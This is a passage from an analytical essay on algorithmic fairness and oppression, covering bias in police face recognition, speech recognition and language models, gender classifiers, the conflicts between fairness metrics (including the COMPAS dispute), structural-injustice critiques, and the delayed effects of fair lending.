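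That fall is hard to interpret. On the laboratory's photographs, a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches, so either many of the lost leads pointed to innocent people, or images from real crimes are so much worse that correct matches score low too. To find out which, the police would need to count how many of the lost leads had led them to the right person.

The police and the Home Office would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. But the Home Office's *Summary* says the software finds the right person over 99% of the time at the operational setting, and the laboratory reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the two figures are comparable, police are using a setting at which the bias is large. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)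 that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. Police may also have had a better version available, since Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that upgrades since the version they use had significantly reduced the bias.

The original fault could have been an error in training, but the setting was kept even though police chiefs knew it was biased. They wanted leads, and nothing suggests that they wanted to harm Black women, so this is a good example of what Young described as oppression without an intending oppressor.

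The Home Office's main defence is human review, in which a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although it is unknown how many people they had wrongly questioned. However, Grother considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at a group they rarely see. Officers therefore have to catch mistakes among lookalikes selected by an algorithm that compares faces better than they do.

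In the United States, review had failed to prevent at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to face recognition by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she spent 11 hours in detention for a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. These cases don't show how common such arrests are, because people may never learn that a face search led the police to them.

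The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. It made no errors within a range of thresholds, but some differences between groups returned outside that range.

Live systems, which scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, are just as sensitive to the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found one product equitable at a threshold of 55 but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. The result at 55 is weak evidence of equal treatment, because only three volunteers triggered false alerts, too few for a statistically significant difference, and all three were Black or Asian.

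### Speech recognition

Speech recognition software had a similar gap. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. Excerpts from the two groups were matched for length and for the speaker's age and gender. The error rate was the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. An error rate of 50% or higher makes a transcript almost useless, and this happened with more than a fifth of the Black speakers' excerpts and fewer than 2% of the white speakers' excerpts.

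African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, differs from standard American English in both grammar and pronunciation. To separate the effects of grammar and pronunciation, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The systems still made about twice as many errors with the Black speakers, so unfamiliar pronunciation was a large part of the problem. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may also account for some of the difference.

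Average accuracy has improved since then. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, had an error rate of about 16% on different excerpts from the collection that supplied the Black speakers' interviews. But a lower average error rate does not show that the gap has closed, as the police database example shows. To find out whether it has, researchers would have to test the systems on sale in 2026 with recordings of matched speakers.

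Whisper also sometimes adds whole phrases that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found such phrases in about 1% of its transcripts, and nearly 40% of them were harmful, for example because they added violence. The invented phrases were somewhat more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder, who tend to pause for longer. A doctor who reads such a transcript might believe that the patient said those things.

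### Prejudice against a dialect

Even a system that transcribes someone's words perfectly can treat them differently because of how they speak. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistic method from the 1960s in which listeners judge the same speaker in two different accents. The researchers gave language models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English, and neither mentioned race. "He be working late", for example, means roughly that he usually works late. They then asked the models what a person who says each text is like and compared the probabilities the models assigned to various adjectives.

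The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid". When asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions. The researchers found the hidden associations at least as negative as any recorded in surveys of Americans' stereotypes going back to 1933.

The associations carried over to the models' decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant had been convicted of murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English and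 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

These percentages are useful because only the dialect differed, but they don't predict real verdicts, since no court would decide a case on one social media post. The effects were weaker for other dialects, such as Appalachian English, which suggests that the models weren't just reacting to informal or unusual English in general. Race is harder to separate from class, because many people also treat African American English as a sign of little education.

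The researchers also examined training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those rated highly. This training improved what models said openly about Black people but barely changed their prejudice against the dialect. Larger models showed less open prejudice but were more prejudiced against the dialect. This may help explain why recent hiring audits found little bias against Black names. A name is an obvious sign of race, and developers have trained models to be careful with it. An audit that changed only the names would miss a penalty for the way an applicant writes.

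The newest model in that study was GPT-4, from 2023, and later models may behave differently. In the closest test of more recent models, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits and treated them worse in decisions. In this study, naming the dialect openly made the bias stronger. A plausible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid open racism but not open contempt for, say, Bavarians. The result also suggests that some of this prejudice is against non-standard speech as such. Whether such prejudice amounts to oppression depends on what else the speakers face, and Black Americans face many more connected barriers than Bavarians do.

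### Automatic gender classification and transgender people

In their audit, Buolamwini and Gebru treated a program's gender label as either right or wrong. They had only the labels "male" and "female" to work with, and acknowledged that these do not address transgender identities. The companies did not document whether their programs were meant to detect a person's sex or gender identity. The audit's own labels came from politicians' names, titles and appearance, so it could measure only whether a program's label matched the gender people perceived.

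Os Keyes, a researcher on technology and gender, objected to automatic gender recognition itself. For *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Keyes read 58 papers on the subject. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable and 60% as physiological. A system built on these assumptions can't account for people whose gender differs from what strangers infer from their faces. If such a system controlled the door to a women's changing room, it might lock out a transgender woman, who would then have to explain herself to the staff.

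*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) compared the gender that several commercial services assigned to people in 2,450 Instagram photographs with the gender those people had given in their own hashtags. The services were right for about 98% of people who used the tag "woman", 87% of those who used "transwoman" and 71% of those who used "transman". They were always wrong about people who identified as neither men nor women, because the services could label people only as one or the other.

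More training photographs might make gender classifiers more accurate for transgender men. But neither more photographs nor a third label would stop classifiers from mislabeling non-binary people, because a face doesn't reveal how someone identifies. Keyes therefore wanted researchers to question whether a product needs to infer gender at all. An online shop, for instance, could ask its customers or show everybody the same page. In 2020 Google stopped attaching gender labels to people in photographs, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender classifier.

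### Invisibility and hypervisibility

Hampton sorts harms like these into two kinds. *Invisibility* means that a system fails to detect members of a group or to represent them accurately. Hampton's examples include the errors reported in Gender Shades, which were especially hurtful because slavery's defenders had denied that Black women were fully women, and a Twitter image preview that cropped out the dark-skinned subjects of a Black artist's work, which cost the artist sales. *Hypervisibility* means that a system singles out a group, as predictive policing does with Black neighbourhoods. Hampton also draws on Keyes's essay *Counting the Countless* to argue that companies, governments and doctors use data about transgender people to watch and control them.

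Hampton sees being overlooked and being singled out as a double bind, because both do harm. This double bind also explains why a more accurate system may not be a better one. A gender classifier that recognized every transgender person would no longer misgender them, but an official could use it to find out who was transgender.

The Cognitec software was poor at telling Black women apart, so police searches returned them as suspects too often. The Federation of American Scientists reports a similar effect at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition against shoplifters. False matches were more common in shops serving mostly Black and Asian communities, and staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

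### Does accuracy help the people whom a system used to misidentify?

People who want more accurate police systems can argue that greater accuracy would spare innocent people. At a threshold of 0.80, the earlier algorithm returned the wrong person in one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the test database. The replacement algorithm, correctly set, made no such errors. Black people are also victims of crime and benefit when the police find the right person.

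Hampton would refuse such a system however well it worked, asking why a Black person should want the police to recognize their face. If the police pursue Black people for things they ignore in others, or use face searches to identify protesters, even a system that never errs will help them do it. Buolamwini and Gebru, who wanted better accuracy, also cite research showing that American police were more likely to run face searches on Black people.

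Better systems also tend to get more use. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches a year for members of some group who are not in the database, and 10% return an innocent person, which makes 100 people. A new system errs in only 1% of searches, but the police trust it and run 5,000, so it returns 50 innocent people. That number would exceed the original 100 only if searches grew more than tenfold. Meanwhile the police identify far more people correctly. Something like this may be happening in Britain. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests found a sevenfold increase in correct matches after an upgrade in 2021, and the Home Office has been working to increase the number of searches.

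The National Physical Laboratory pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm. Black people make up 4% of the population of England and Wales but about 10% of the arrests in the figures it used. When it weighted its searches to match those arrests, at a threshold of 0.70, Black people made up 25% of those the software wrongly ranked first. The 25% figure would be different in practice, because the test database held equal numbers of Black, Asian and white people. But the software and the database could account only for the rise from 10% to 25%, so better software would not change the gap between Black people's 4% share of the population and their 10% share of arrests.

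So for a search that the police would run anyway, greater accuracy helps the group, and Hampton's argument gives no reason to prefer software that confuses Black women with one another. The objection is much stronger for searches that the police would think worthwhile only with a better system. Whether those help or harm the group depends on the offences involved and on whether the police search for some groups more readily than others. A police force could provide evidence on this by publishing its searches by ethnic group and offence, before and after an upgrade, along with what happened to the people it identified, rightly or wrongly.

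## What fairness metrics measure and what they leave out

Audits of hiring software and face recognition compare rates between groups, but researchers disagree about which rates should be equal. In 2018 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a talk on 21 definitions of fairness.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most metrics belong to one of three families, which Carey and Wu take from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. To state them, let G be a person's group (a or b), Y the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 if it flags the person, 0 if not). P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the model flags.

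- Independence requires P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The model must flag the same share of each group.
- Separation requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), both for y = 0 and for y = 1. Among people with the same outcome, the model must flag the same share of each group, which makes the true and false positive rates equal.
- Sufficiency requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = d, G = b), both for d = 0 and for d = 1. A flag, or the lack of one, must mean the same chance of the outcome in each group, which makes precision equal.

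The four-fifths rule is a relaxed form of independence. An employer could satisfy independence while choosing men carefully and women at random, as long as it hired the same share of each. Independence also rules out perfect prediction whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Many models give a score instead of a yes or no. For these models, sufficiency becomes calibration, which means that a score of 7, for example, must correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group.

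### Why the criteria conflict

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used one equation to show why sufficiency and separation conflict. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The model flags a share of these, the true positive rate (TPR), which gives TPR × pN true positives. If precision (PPV) is 60%, every 60 true positives come with 40 false ones. In general, the number of false positives is the number of true positives times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

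FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Here is an invented score that predicts reoffending, with precision and true positive rate both at 60%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
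| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

An engineer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% and keep precision at 60%, but the model would then flag only 26% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of group B's. More training data won't remove the conflict unless the model becomes good enough never to flag anyone wrongly.

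Independence conflicts with the other two for similar reasons. In a group with base rate p, the model flags a share equal to p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the model must flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate, unless it is no better than guessing. If the model instead flags the same share of each group, and a flag or its absence implies the same probability of the outcome in each, the groups must have the same base rate.

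According to *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of critics of fairness research in machine learning, researchers who studied employment and educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that some definitions of fairness were incompatible.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts to rate defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to get a low-risk score. ProPublica was therefore objecting that COMPAS violated separation.

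Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally precise for both groups, and other researchers found that COMPAS was well calibrated. Both replies use sufficiency as the standard of fairness. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. Among these defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable. A large gap remained with a cut-off of 7 instead of the 4 that ProPublica had used, which some critics had objected to.

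The equation explains only part of the gap, though. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The reported gap was larger because COMPAS also flagged a greater share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

The effect of a gap in false positive rates depends on how a court uses the score. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the groups is the added time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk score added two years, people in group A of the invented example who would not reoffend would serve about five and a half months more, on average, than their counterparts in group B. If it added two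 months, the difference would be about two weeks. A court can therefore reduce the harm without changing the model by giving high-risk scores lighter consequences. Some scores, such as one that federal probation officers use, are meant to direct support to high-risk people, in which case the group with more false positives gets more help.

The mathematics shows that somebody had to choose between the two criteria, but not which one they should have chosen. When a false positive means jail, ProPublica's measure deserves more attention, because it describes what happens to people who would not have reoffended. Equal precision matters more to a judge who has to know what a score of 8 means for a particular defendant.

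### How people came to be in the data

Both sides of the dispute counted only people whom the police had arrested and the county had scored, so comparing those people cannot show whether the police arrested too many Black residents.

The outcome column has the same problem. Weinberg reports an objection by Ochigame and colleagues that such data record arrests, convictions and imprisonment, not crimes. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36% and 24%. A score can be perfectly calibrated to those records and still make the first group look 50% more dangerous than the second. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) warns researchers about "naturalization", the habit of treating a racial inequality as just the way things are. Putting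 51% and 39% into the equation without asking where the figures came from is an example.

Auditors can also apply fairness metrics to earlier stages, such as whom the police stop or who sees a job advertisement, and they can use crime surveys to help check the recorded outcomes. But this requires records, and an employer has none for people who never applied because they had heard that the company didn't hire people like them.

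Better data would also leave one part of the objection unanswered. Green and Hu, whom Weinberg quotes, argue that using even an accurate prediction can punish Black people for having lived in circumstances that lead to crime. They object to using such predictions for punishment, and an auditor does not address that objection by measuring the predictions more carefully.

### Equal harm

Hampton offers a thought experiment in which the police target white men. If a city's police wrongly stop 300 of every 1,000 innocent Black residents and 100 of every 1,000 innocent white residents, the city could close the gap by stopping 200 fewer innocent Black residents per thousand, or by stopping 200 more innocent white residents per thousand, which would help no Black resident. A metric that records only the difference between the two rates gives both policies the same perfect score.

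This is a serious fault in any metric used alone, but it is easy to repair. An auditor can report the rates as well as the gap between them, or adopt a rule against making one group worse off for the sake of equality. Lazar and Stone proposed such a rule, which Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) discuss in *Evidence Without Injustice*. Under Lazar and Stone's rule, an algorithm is just only if nobody could improve its performance for the disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss for the advantaged one. The city that stops more white residents fails this test because it could have stopped fewer Black residents instead.

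The repair works because fewer wrongful stops are plainly better. It doesn't settle how many stops the city should make or whether the city should use the software at all. Hampton's larger complaint is that debates about equal treatment leave out those questions.

### The five abstraction traps

Computer scientists routinely describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit, which works well for most software, misleads people who study fairness. They describe five traps, mostly with examples from American courts:

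- The framing trap is to check the model and not the whole system that makes the decision. A defendant needs to know whether the judge will release her, set bail or detain her, and judges don't always follow the score.
- The portability trap is to move a "fair" tool to a setting it was not designed for. Even two courts may differ enough for this to go wrong.
- The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. In law, an employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires the same worker for another reason may not, although the outcome is identical.
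- The ripple effect trap is to ignore how people change once the tool arrives. Judges who see risk scores at sentencing may come to care more about locking up dangerous people and less about rehabilitation.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer involves technology. A researcher who improves a score that predicts missed court dates may never ask whether people miss them because they are poor.

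The framing trap can undo a fairness guarantee. Suppose that, among defendants who would have returned to court, a tool wrongly flags 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants. If judges detain 90% of the flagged Black defendants but only 50% of the flagged white ones, these flags lead to the wrongful detention of 18% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white ones, even though the tool satisfies the metric.

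But the example also contains a reply to this objection, because the last two figures are false positive rates too, calculated for the judges' decisions instead of the tool's. Selbst and colleagues say researchers can avoid the formalism trap without rejecting mathematics, and they call most of the individual work in the field excellent on its own terms. They advise including at least one social element, such as the judge, in any analysis, though they admit that including everything would destroy the benefit of simplifying.

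Testing a tool again in each new setting can help with the portability trap, and comparing a setting before and after the tool arrives can help with the ripple effect trap. Measurement helps much less with the other two traps. Weinberg's survey includes a historical warning about the formalism trap. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged the way American insurers sorted people into risk classes, the industry promoted "actuarial fairness" as a complex technical matter. The argument moved from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

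### Race and sex as variables

Every metric needs a column that assigns each person to a group. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked where the race column in the COMPAS data came from. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told them he didn't know how Broward County had classified people. The categories nearly matched those of the US census, except that "Hispanic" counted as a race and there was no category for Pacific Islanders. Some police forces ask people for their race, while others copy it from state records or rely on an officer's impression. A person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

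Errors in recorded group membership usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the actual false positive rates for two groups are 40% and 20%, and a fifth of the people recorded in each group belong to the other. The measured rates will be 36% and 24%, so the gap will appear to be 12 points instead of 20, even though nobody's treatment has improved.

Hanna and colleagues make the deeper objection that race, unlike blood type, is not a natural property of a person. Governments and other institutions created racial categories, often to rank people, and the categories work differently in different places. Researchers who treat race as a fixed attribute may look for the cause of a disparity in the people it affects and overlook the institutions.

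They think researchers should still record race, since otherwise nobody could find out whether a system works worse for Black people. They reject a proposal by Benthall and Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones computed from patterns of segregation, because race has real effects even though people invented it, and people would still read the new categories as race. They recommend choosing the aspect of race that suits the harm, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they sorted faces by skin type. For wrongful police stops, the officer's impression of a person's race may matter more than the person's own answer on a form.

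Causal methods examine what causes a prediction instead of comparing rates across groups. One of them, counterfactual fairness, considers a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person been of a different race. Researchers draw a diagram in which arrows lead, for example, from race to neighbourhood, from neighbourhood to arrests and from arrests to the score. They then change the value of race and follow the effects along the arrows. Some versions allow race to affect the prediction through certain paths, such as a genetic marker that affects a disease, but not through others, such as a zip code.

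Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to this picture. As Loi and colleagues summarize the objection, race is bound up with where people live, which schools they attend and which jobs they can get. In a society like this, these conditions are part of what race is, so nobody can change a person's race and hold everything else constant. For example, asking how a Black defendant from a segregated district would have scored as a white man with exactly the same life means imagining someone who could hardly exist.

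That seems right about whole lives, but some causal questions still make sense. When researchers swap the name on a résumé, they change only a signal of race. The result shows how the model responds to that signal, not the total effect of race on the applicant's chances.

### In defence of metrics, and Hedden's coins

The people who developed the metrics claimed less for them than critics sometimes imply. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A metric lets other people inspect the choice of criterion. Northpointe favoured equal precision and ProPublica equal error rates, and anyone could see what each choice would sacrifice. The equation also applies to a judge who decides by instinct, although nobody asks her which criterion she prefers. If her decisions to detain are equally precise for two groups with different base rates, her error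 rates will differ between them.

Metrics have also exposed harms that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The health-care tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted spending equally well for Black and white patients, and its scores looked sensible to the hospital. But when the researchers tested calibration using illness as the outcome, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Theories of oppression can explain this disparity, but measuring it required a test like this one.

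In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argued that most fairness metrics are not requirements of fairness. In Hedden's example, people each hold a coin with a known bias and stand in one of two rooms. A predictor reads the bias on each coin and predicts heads if the chance of heads is above 50%. It ignores the room, applies the same rule to everyone and has the best information anyone could have, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair.

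Suppose room A holds ten people with coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten with coins that land heads 10% of the time. In room B, the figures are 60% and 40%. On average, half the coins in each room will land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the predictor has a 10% false positive rate and 90% precision in room A, compared with 40% and 60% in room B. It violates separation and equal precision although it has wronged nobody. Of the criteria Hedden considered, only calibration remains a possible requirement for fairness, since a coin marked 60% has the same chance of landing heads in either room.

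This is a strong argument against treating an unequal error rate as proof of an unfair model. It applies less clearly to COMPAS, because no court has perfect information about anyone's chance of reoffending, and the rooms in Hedden's example have no history. If the people who run the building had spent decades bending the coins in room B, most of us would want to know why, even if the predictor estimated the bent coins' odds correctly. Hedden's conclusion about the predictor leaves open whether the building is just. Hedden and the critics of oppression agree that a metric can't settle whether a practice is fair, but for different reasons.

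### Kasirzadeh and Mandy's loan

Some researchers have tried to bring social structure into fairness theory. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) treats most fairness metrics as principles for distributing a good, such as a loan, at the point where the algorithm decides. Structural injustice, in Young's sense, comes from many people and institutions pursuing their own aims, mostly within accepted rules. Distributing one good more evenly may not reduce that injustice.

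Kasirzadeh gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has pushed up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan, and the company's algorithm awards her the maximum because its designers built in an equal opportunity metric. The company boasts that it has put social justice into practice. Mandy still can't afford the rents, and she will probably end up deep in debt.

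An auditor who compared approval rates or errors would find nothing wrong. Under Kasirzadeh's approach, the auditor would ask why Mandy needed the loan and whether the algorithm's owner had contributed to her situation. The approach then assigns responsibility for improving things according to four considerations that Young proposed: a participant's power, privilege, interest in changing the structure, and ability to organize with others. The company has a high degree of power and privilege.

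Kasirzadeh wisely treats this approach as a complement to metrics, not a replacement. It doesn't measure how much of the rise in rents the company caused, and a city that wanted to act would still need that figure. Fair lending also helps applicants whose problem is a prejudiced bank rather than an unaffordable city.

### Measuring places as well as people

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring social determinants, which it defines as conditions of a place or institution that social forces have shaped, such as school funding or air pollution. The boundaries of the place must not depend on the characteristics of the people being described. A zip code itself doesn't qualify, because it is only a label and "one cannot improve a zip code", but the funding of the schools within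 it does.

Tang and colleagues' data show that comparisons by race and sex can hide large differences within each group. In California, Black women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In a Midwestern hospital network, white women in poor areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas, although the network used the same guideline everywhere. A standard metric would group all these white women together. Tang and colleagues suggest also comparing a model's results across levels of deprivation and tracking the differences as conditions in each area change.

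They also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that remedies based only on race can create new injustices. In the model, applicants' preparation depends on whether they grew up in a rich or a poor region, and the college reserves places for minority applicants. A majority applicant from the poor region may then need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region. This becomes more likely as the regions grow more equal; when the gap is very large, minority applicants from the rich region still need the higher score.

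The model assumes that race makes no difference to preparation within a region, so it leaves out racism inside a school, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore can't support replacing race with region. They also consider the objection that a social determinant is just another sensitive attribute. This is nearly true of the arithmetic, since an auditor would compare rates across areas just as across races. In practice, though, a government can fund a school or open a clinic, and a gap that follows school funding or access to clinics suggests what to change.

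### Evidence in a just world

Loi and colleagues propose a test for the evidence that a system relies on. They compare two kinds of policing software. One sends patrols where past crime was high. After someone reports a violent crime, the other searches footage from cameras spread evenly across the city. Both may send officers mostly to the same minority neighbourhoods. An engineer could adjust them until their false positive rates matched, but many people would still find the first less fair.

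They suggest this is because the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice to different degrees. To test a piece of evidence, they work out why it points to the outcome and check whether that connection runs through an unjust social process. If it does, they ask whether the evidence would still count in a similar world without that process. Camera footage passes, because a camera would record a robbery in any society. Past crime in a neighbourhood often fails, because segregation and a lack of investment are much of the reason crime concentrates there. Past thefts at a busy railway station pass, because crowds attract pickpockets everywhere.

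Some evidence predicts an outcome only because of injustice. Officials should be cautious about using such evidence to punish people, but it can be an extra reason to help them. Suppose a hospital must ration an expensive drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective, it would do so in a just world too. If unstable housing predicts that treatment will fail only because patients miss appointments, the hospital should help them attend rather than deny them the drug. A metric that compared success rates for the two predictions would not distinguish these cases.

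Nobody can observe a world without segregation, but Loi and colleagues answer that the test needs only reasonable confidence, based on what researchers know about causes. That knowledge will often be enough for zip codes and credit, but it is less clear that it is enough for criminal records. Loi and colleagues think that whether past convictions would predict future crime in a just society depends on why those convictions predict it now. COMPAS relies on this kind of information.

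The test detects evidence that is useful only because of injustice, but it misses evidence that injustice has made less reliable. The health-care tool, for example, used spending as evidence of need. In a just world, equally ill patients would have more equal access to care, so spending would be better evidence of need than it is now. The tool would therefore pass the test, although it put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones. An ordinary comparison between groups works better in such cases.

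### Intersectional fairness

All these approaches require choosing which groups to compare. In the 1970s case DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, although it employed white women and Black men. The court refused to let them combine race and sex in one claim. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw later used the case to explain intersectionality, the idea that forms of oppression such as racism and sexism interact and can't be understood separately.

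An auditor can avoid the court's mistake by comparing all four combinations of race and sex instead of checking each trait separately. But Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that splitting people into smaller groups captures only part of intersectionality. They want researchers to examine how institutions produce disadvantage, consider the experience of the people affected, and sometimes decide against using a system. In the General Motors case, the women had lost their jobs in layoffs by seniority. The rule treated everyone alike on paper, but it hit Black women hardest because the company had hired them last. A table of layoffs by race and sex would show the gap, but an auditor would have to study the company's history to learn that past exclusion had caused it.

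Fairness metrics are also less reliable for small groups. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and disability status make 80 groups, and some will contain very few people. If a group has 16 members who stayed well, and the true false positive rate is 25%, the measured rate could by chance fall anywhere from about 5% to 45%. With 1,600 such members, the range is about 23% to 27%. Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that standard metrics often raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Its alternative adapts the statistical test to the size of the group and reports the smallest gap that the data could reveal, so an auditor can tell whether a model treats a group equally or there is too little data to judge.

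Ferrara also looks for unequal treatment behind equal results. A hiring model might favour women on one feature and penalize them on another, so the effects cancel out and men and women get the same share of interviews. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the groups are not treated equally in Ferrara's sense. This definition is strict, because a job-relevant feature that is more common in one group could also reveal a person's group. An employer would still have to judge whether the feature belongs in the model.

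Both methods may find nothing for the smallest groups. If only three deaf Black women applied for a job, a researcher would learn more from asking them what happened than from calculating their rejection rate.

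## Fairness methods that can harm the groups they are meant to protect

Using a fairness method to close a gap between groups, unlike only measuring the gap, changes who gets a loan, a scan or an interview. Those changes can hurt the people the method was supposed to help.

### When a loan does harm

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a fairness metric. In their main simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

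75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A borrower gains points on average only if their chance of repaying is above 2/3. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average, while one with a 60% chance loses 15. Both loans count the same towards an approval rate.

If the bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, it profits only from borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It therefore turns away people with a chance between 67% and 80%, whom a loan would help on average. A rule that makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group does good as long as the extra loans go to these people. Once they all have loans, any further lending goes to people with a chance below 67%, whom a loan would harm on average.

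In an invented group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. A bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Members approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12.0 |
| 60 | +4.5 |
| 80 | −3.0 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank approves 20. The group's average score rises most when the bank approves 40. At 60 the score still rises, but less than it would without the rule, and at 80 it falls.

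If the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, the effect on the disadvantaged group depends partly on its size. Suppose 80% of the other customers have a 92% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. If the two groups are equally large, the bank will approve 40% of each, because beyond that point it would lose more on the disadvantaged group than it would gain on the others. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 18% of customers, its losses hardly matter to the bank, which will approve 80% of each group. The rule gives the disadvantaged group its best result when the groups are equally large, but lowers its scores when it is the smaller one.

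Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal approval rates lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the same requirement did not lower the score. Requiring equal true positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would repay, didn't lower the score in either case. But they also found settings where equal true positive rates do harm and equal approval rates help.

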